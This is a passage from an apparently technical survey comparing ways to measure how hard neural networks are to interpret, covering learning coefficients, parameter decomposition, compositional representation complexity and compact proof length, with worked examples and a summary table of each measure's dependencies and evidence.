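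The estimates are less reliable than the theory. They depend on the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of samples, none of which affect the true coefficient. They can even be negative, which the true coefficient cannot be, because the volume shrinks with ε. Hoogland and van Wingerden care less about exact values than about whether the estimates rank networks correctly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge, and that convergence is hard to check when the true value is unknown. The paper's exact method is for models with two parameters.

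Bounds are available for some larger models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives one from a formula, without sampling. A blog post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, uses the number of directions in which the loss curves, r, and the total number of parameters, d:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound on λ was already known, and the upper bound is the blogger's own result. In the spiral classifier with 2,181 parameters, the loss looked constant in 2,000 directions. If the curvature in those directions is exactly zero, λ is between 90.5 and 590.5. That rules out the regular value of 1,090.5 but leaves a wide range.

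### Does the coefficient say anything about inspection?

Much of the evidence for the coefficient is about generalisation. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026), for example, reports that changes in λ during training track when a network starts to do well on new examples.

Some evidence suggests that λ reflects the algorithm a network uses. According to *Patterning* (2026), when several algorithms achieve the same loss, λ determines which one Bayesian learning favours. In a forum comment, *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, a researcher reports that λ closely matched the known complexity of both memorising and general solutions to modular addition. This comparison is the most relevant because the explanations were known independently. But it covers only one unusually regular task, and the researcher was describing their own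 project.

The coefficient has also helped researchers decide which parts of a network to examine. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured it for individual attention heads in a two-layer language model and followed how the heads specialised during training. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland discusses how this work led to a previously unknown circuit. λ is therefore useful for inspection, but this does not mean that networks with a higher λ take longer to inspect.

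In at least one case, λ fell while a network was gaining structure. In the discussion below Hoogland and van Wingerden's post, the researchers describe a small language model learning to continue patterns from earlier in a text. When the first attention heads needed for this began to form, λ fell and the loss hardly changed. λ rose again as the rest of the circuit formed. The researchers could not say in what sense the model had become simpler.

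A low coefficient also doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to explain. ARC's 432-parameter network has only 416 independently adjustable numbers after accounting for rescaling, so the coefficient λ is at most half that, or 208. ARC still cannot explain the network fully.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Another measure is the length of an explanation. ARC's surprise accounting measures this for explanations people have written. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) try to find the parts of an explanation automatically. They split a network's weights into components, each a full set of weights that are mostly zero or close to it. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible.

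They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix has rank 1 if it is the product of one column and one row, and rank r if it takes r such products to build it. If there are C components, the cost of describing what the network uses for one input is

the sum over active components of (log₂ C + α·r)

where log₂ C is the number of bits needed to say which component is active, r is its total rank, and α is the number of bits used to state each strength.

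The smallest example is a network that stores five features in two numbers, using a weight matrix with two rows and five columns. The natural components are the five columns. With α = 8, an input with one active feature takes log₂ 5 + 8, or 10.3 bits, to describe. Treating the whole matrix as one component takes 16 bits, because its rank is 2 and there is no need to say which component is active. But if two features are active, the five-part description needs 20.6 bits. Splitting the matrix therefore gives the shorter description only if inputs have fewer than about 1.55 active features on average.

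The components that Braun and colleagues trained for this network pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns but were about 11% too short. The method was fragile at this size and needed an adjustment that did not help elsewhere. It worked better on a network with 40 features and 10 dimensions.

A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 functions, one for each input. No neuron-by-neuron description could list these functions separately, but the method found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues switched off half the components at random, the output changed little if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but the error rose sharply if those components were switched off. Some components also computed part of a second function, which suggests that the split was not perfect.

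Randomly removing components guards against a trick that would make any network look simple. Someone could take unrelated networks, each good at one task, and call them components. Adding one more component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, would make the components sum to the original weights. Each task would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the original network works. Braun and colleagues therefore require that unused components can be removed partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output.

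Checking every combination is impossible, so the method estimates each component's importance from how small changes in the weights affect the outputs. This takes one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights) for each output. A language model with GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 outputs per token, so applying the method directly would take an enormous amount of computation.

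Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed another method based on the same three requirements. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a small language model, including its attention layers, which are difficult for transcoders and sparse autoencoders. They used the components to draw attribution graphs for some prompts and could interpret parts of the graphs. They also found that removing components adversarially was important for identifying which ones the model needed, and they think this casts some doubt on the parts of networks that other methods have identified.

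In the toy networks, the correct parts were known and the method mostly found them, which supports using description length to look for mechanisms. It is weaker evidence for using the number of bits to rank networks by difficulty, because the experiments did not test whether networks with shorter descriptions take less time to understand. Some parts may also be hard to describe. Even in weight-sparse transformers, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found a single short description for only 12 to 31% of the weights.

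### Counting wiring as well as components

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that also includes the connections between parts. They draw a network as a diagram of boxes, which compute something, and wires, which carry the results. The representation complexity is

bits for the diagram + bits for the contents of each distinct box.

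Dividing a box in a diagram into smaller boxes makes each one simpler but the diagram larger, so the best level of detail is somewhere between one huge box and thousands of tiny ones.

The worked example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour. It has 64 inputs and four outputs, for two animals and two colours. The code uses 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire.

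| Description | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate boxes for animal and colour, with a shared input | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the shared input to colour removed | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest and the easiest to follow, because the colour part no longer depends on the animal part. But the parameter count ranks the three descriptions in the same order, so this example gives no reason to prefer the new measure. The number of nonlinear units is zero for all three.

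Calculating the representation complexity of a chosen diagram is trivial. Most of the effort goes into finding a better diagram that computes the same function.

Gauderis and colleagues separate representation complexity from interpretation complexity, which is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to ideas that a particular person already has. They therefore do not claim that a short description is always easy to understand. A new diagram shortens the overall explanation only if it saves more bits in representation than it adds in interpretation. For instance, replacing several linear parts with one compact nonlinear part could make the explanation harder for the reader to understand.

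The guarantee of an improvement holds only if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. That condition assumes much of what a measure of difficulty needs to establish, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple code in their example does not meet it. They do not test their theory on people. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, a shorter way of writing the rules made people slower, which is a reason for caution.

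### How long a proof has to be

An explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

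Gross and colleagues examined one of these networks and found a simple mechanism. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to into the output. The other 150 networks work the same way.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights whose result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Its length is the amount of arithmetic it takes. Running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences is a valid proof, but a long one that requires no understanding. The table compares it with some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. They rounded the amounts of arithmetic to powers of two.

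| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention and direct-path matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplification, with a cruder limit on its error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

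The strategy in the second row relies on the structure of a one-layer attention network. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original. The strategy cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The proofs that need less computation use the worst case for each part of the network separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes 10 − y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first part before taking the minimum, which gives the correct total of 10. This averaging step doubled the guaranteed accuracy in the table with about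 the same amount of arithmetic.

Gross and colleagues measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The count was about a billion for checking every sequence, but 4,000 to 16,000 for the strategies that use the mechanism. Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the explanation better also had tighter guarantees. In the group with the clearest trend, how closely the attention matrix matched its simplified form accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. All 151 networks have the same number of parameters, so a parameter count could not have distinguished them.

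Proof length can also grow when the parameter count hardly changes. Lengthening the sequences from four numbers to five adds only 32 parameters. According to the paper's formulas, checking every sequence would take 80 times as much arithmetic, but the strategy in the second row would take only about 1.6 times as much.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, because the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects its simplicity. However, a researcher has to find the explanation and turn it into a proof before measuring anything. The result is also only an upper limit on the difficulty, because a shorter proof may exist.

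Proof length may also be a poor measure of how well people understand a network. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the proof had to assume that the small errors added up in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, so someone could understand the mechanism well and still have no short proof. ARC's mechanistic estimates, which do not assume the worst case, may avoid this problem.

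The experiment covered one simple task and networks without MLPs, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. The experiment is still the most direct evidence for any of these newer measures, at least when the goal is to prove something about a network.

### Do these measures depend too much on arbitrary choices?

All of these measures depend on something outside the network, such as a code, a dataset or an acceptable error. In the classifier example, changing the code can reverse which of two descriptions is shorter. If each parameter takes 1 bit instead of 8, the single box takes 304 bits and the most detailed description takes 344. This reversal happens whenever a box or wire takes more than about nine times as many bits as a parameter. However, removing the shared input to the colour part always shortens the description, because it removes both wiring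 and parameters.

A better choice of code can only partly solve this. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. That change may be negligible for a description of millions of bits, but not for one of 1,744 bits.

Similarly, the number of parts in a parameter decomposition depends partly on the precision α that the researcher chooses. Suppose there are 1,024 components, two of which have rank 1 and are often active together. Merging them shortens the description if both are active in more than α/(10 + α) of the cases where at least one is. This threshold is 44% with α = 8 and 75% with α = 30.

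Raw counts also depend on choices, such as whether to include embeddings and how to count normalisation layers, so the objection favours them less than it might seem to. But two people who agree on a counting rule will always get the same number, while their estimates of λ for the same network and data may differ.

A measure's dependence on the data or the allowed error can also be an advantage. How hard a network is to verify depends on which inputs the proof must cover, so no measure that ignores the inputs can track that difficulty.

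Measures that depend on a dataset can miss behaviour that the data do not trigger. Suppose a network has a mechanism that responds only to a phrase that never appears in the dataset. Changing the mechanism's weights would not affect the loss, so the mechanism would add nothing to λ. It would also never be active in a parameter decomposition based on that dataset. A failure on one sequence in 16 million would barely affect a proof of average accuracy. The parameter count includes the mechanism's weights but does not reveal that the mechanism exists.

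### The measures compared

The table includes the raw counts and the main alternatives from earlier sections. The last column lists only evidence about inspection, not about predicting performance on new data.

| Measure | What it depends on besides the network | Work needed | Evidence that it tracks inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Rules for embeddings and shared weights | Almost none | People followed a linear model with three parameters better than one with nine |
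| Nonlinear units | What counts as one unit | Almost none | Recurrent networks with few ReLUs often had simpler mechanisms at a nearly fixed parameter count |
| Operations per run | The input | Very little | People took longer as operations increased |
| Intrinsic dimension | Training method and standard of success | Many training runs | None found |
| Effective dimensionality | Data, scaling of the weights and a chosen constant | Calculating curvatures | None found |
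| Visited linear regions | The runs observed | Running the network | Each region has one linear rule to examine |
| Unstable ReLUs | The inputs a proof must cover | Calculating bounds | Reducing them made verification 4 to 13 times faster |
| Circuit size | The task and acceptable loss | A search for each task | Researchers could explain three small circuits, and one explanation predicted an unknown error |
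| Total surprise | What counts as a coincidence | Expert analysis | ARC's judgement on very small networks |
| Local learning coefficient | Data and, in practice, sampling settings | Many extra training steps | Reported match with known algorithms for modular addition |
| Parameter decomposition | Data and precision | Training the components | Found known mechanisms in toy networks |
| Representation complexity | The code and the diagram | Little, once a diagram is available | A worked example, but no test on people |
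| Proof length | Input distribution and required accuracy | Expert analysis, then computation | Better understanding gave shorter proofs for 151 small transformers |
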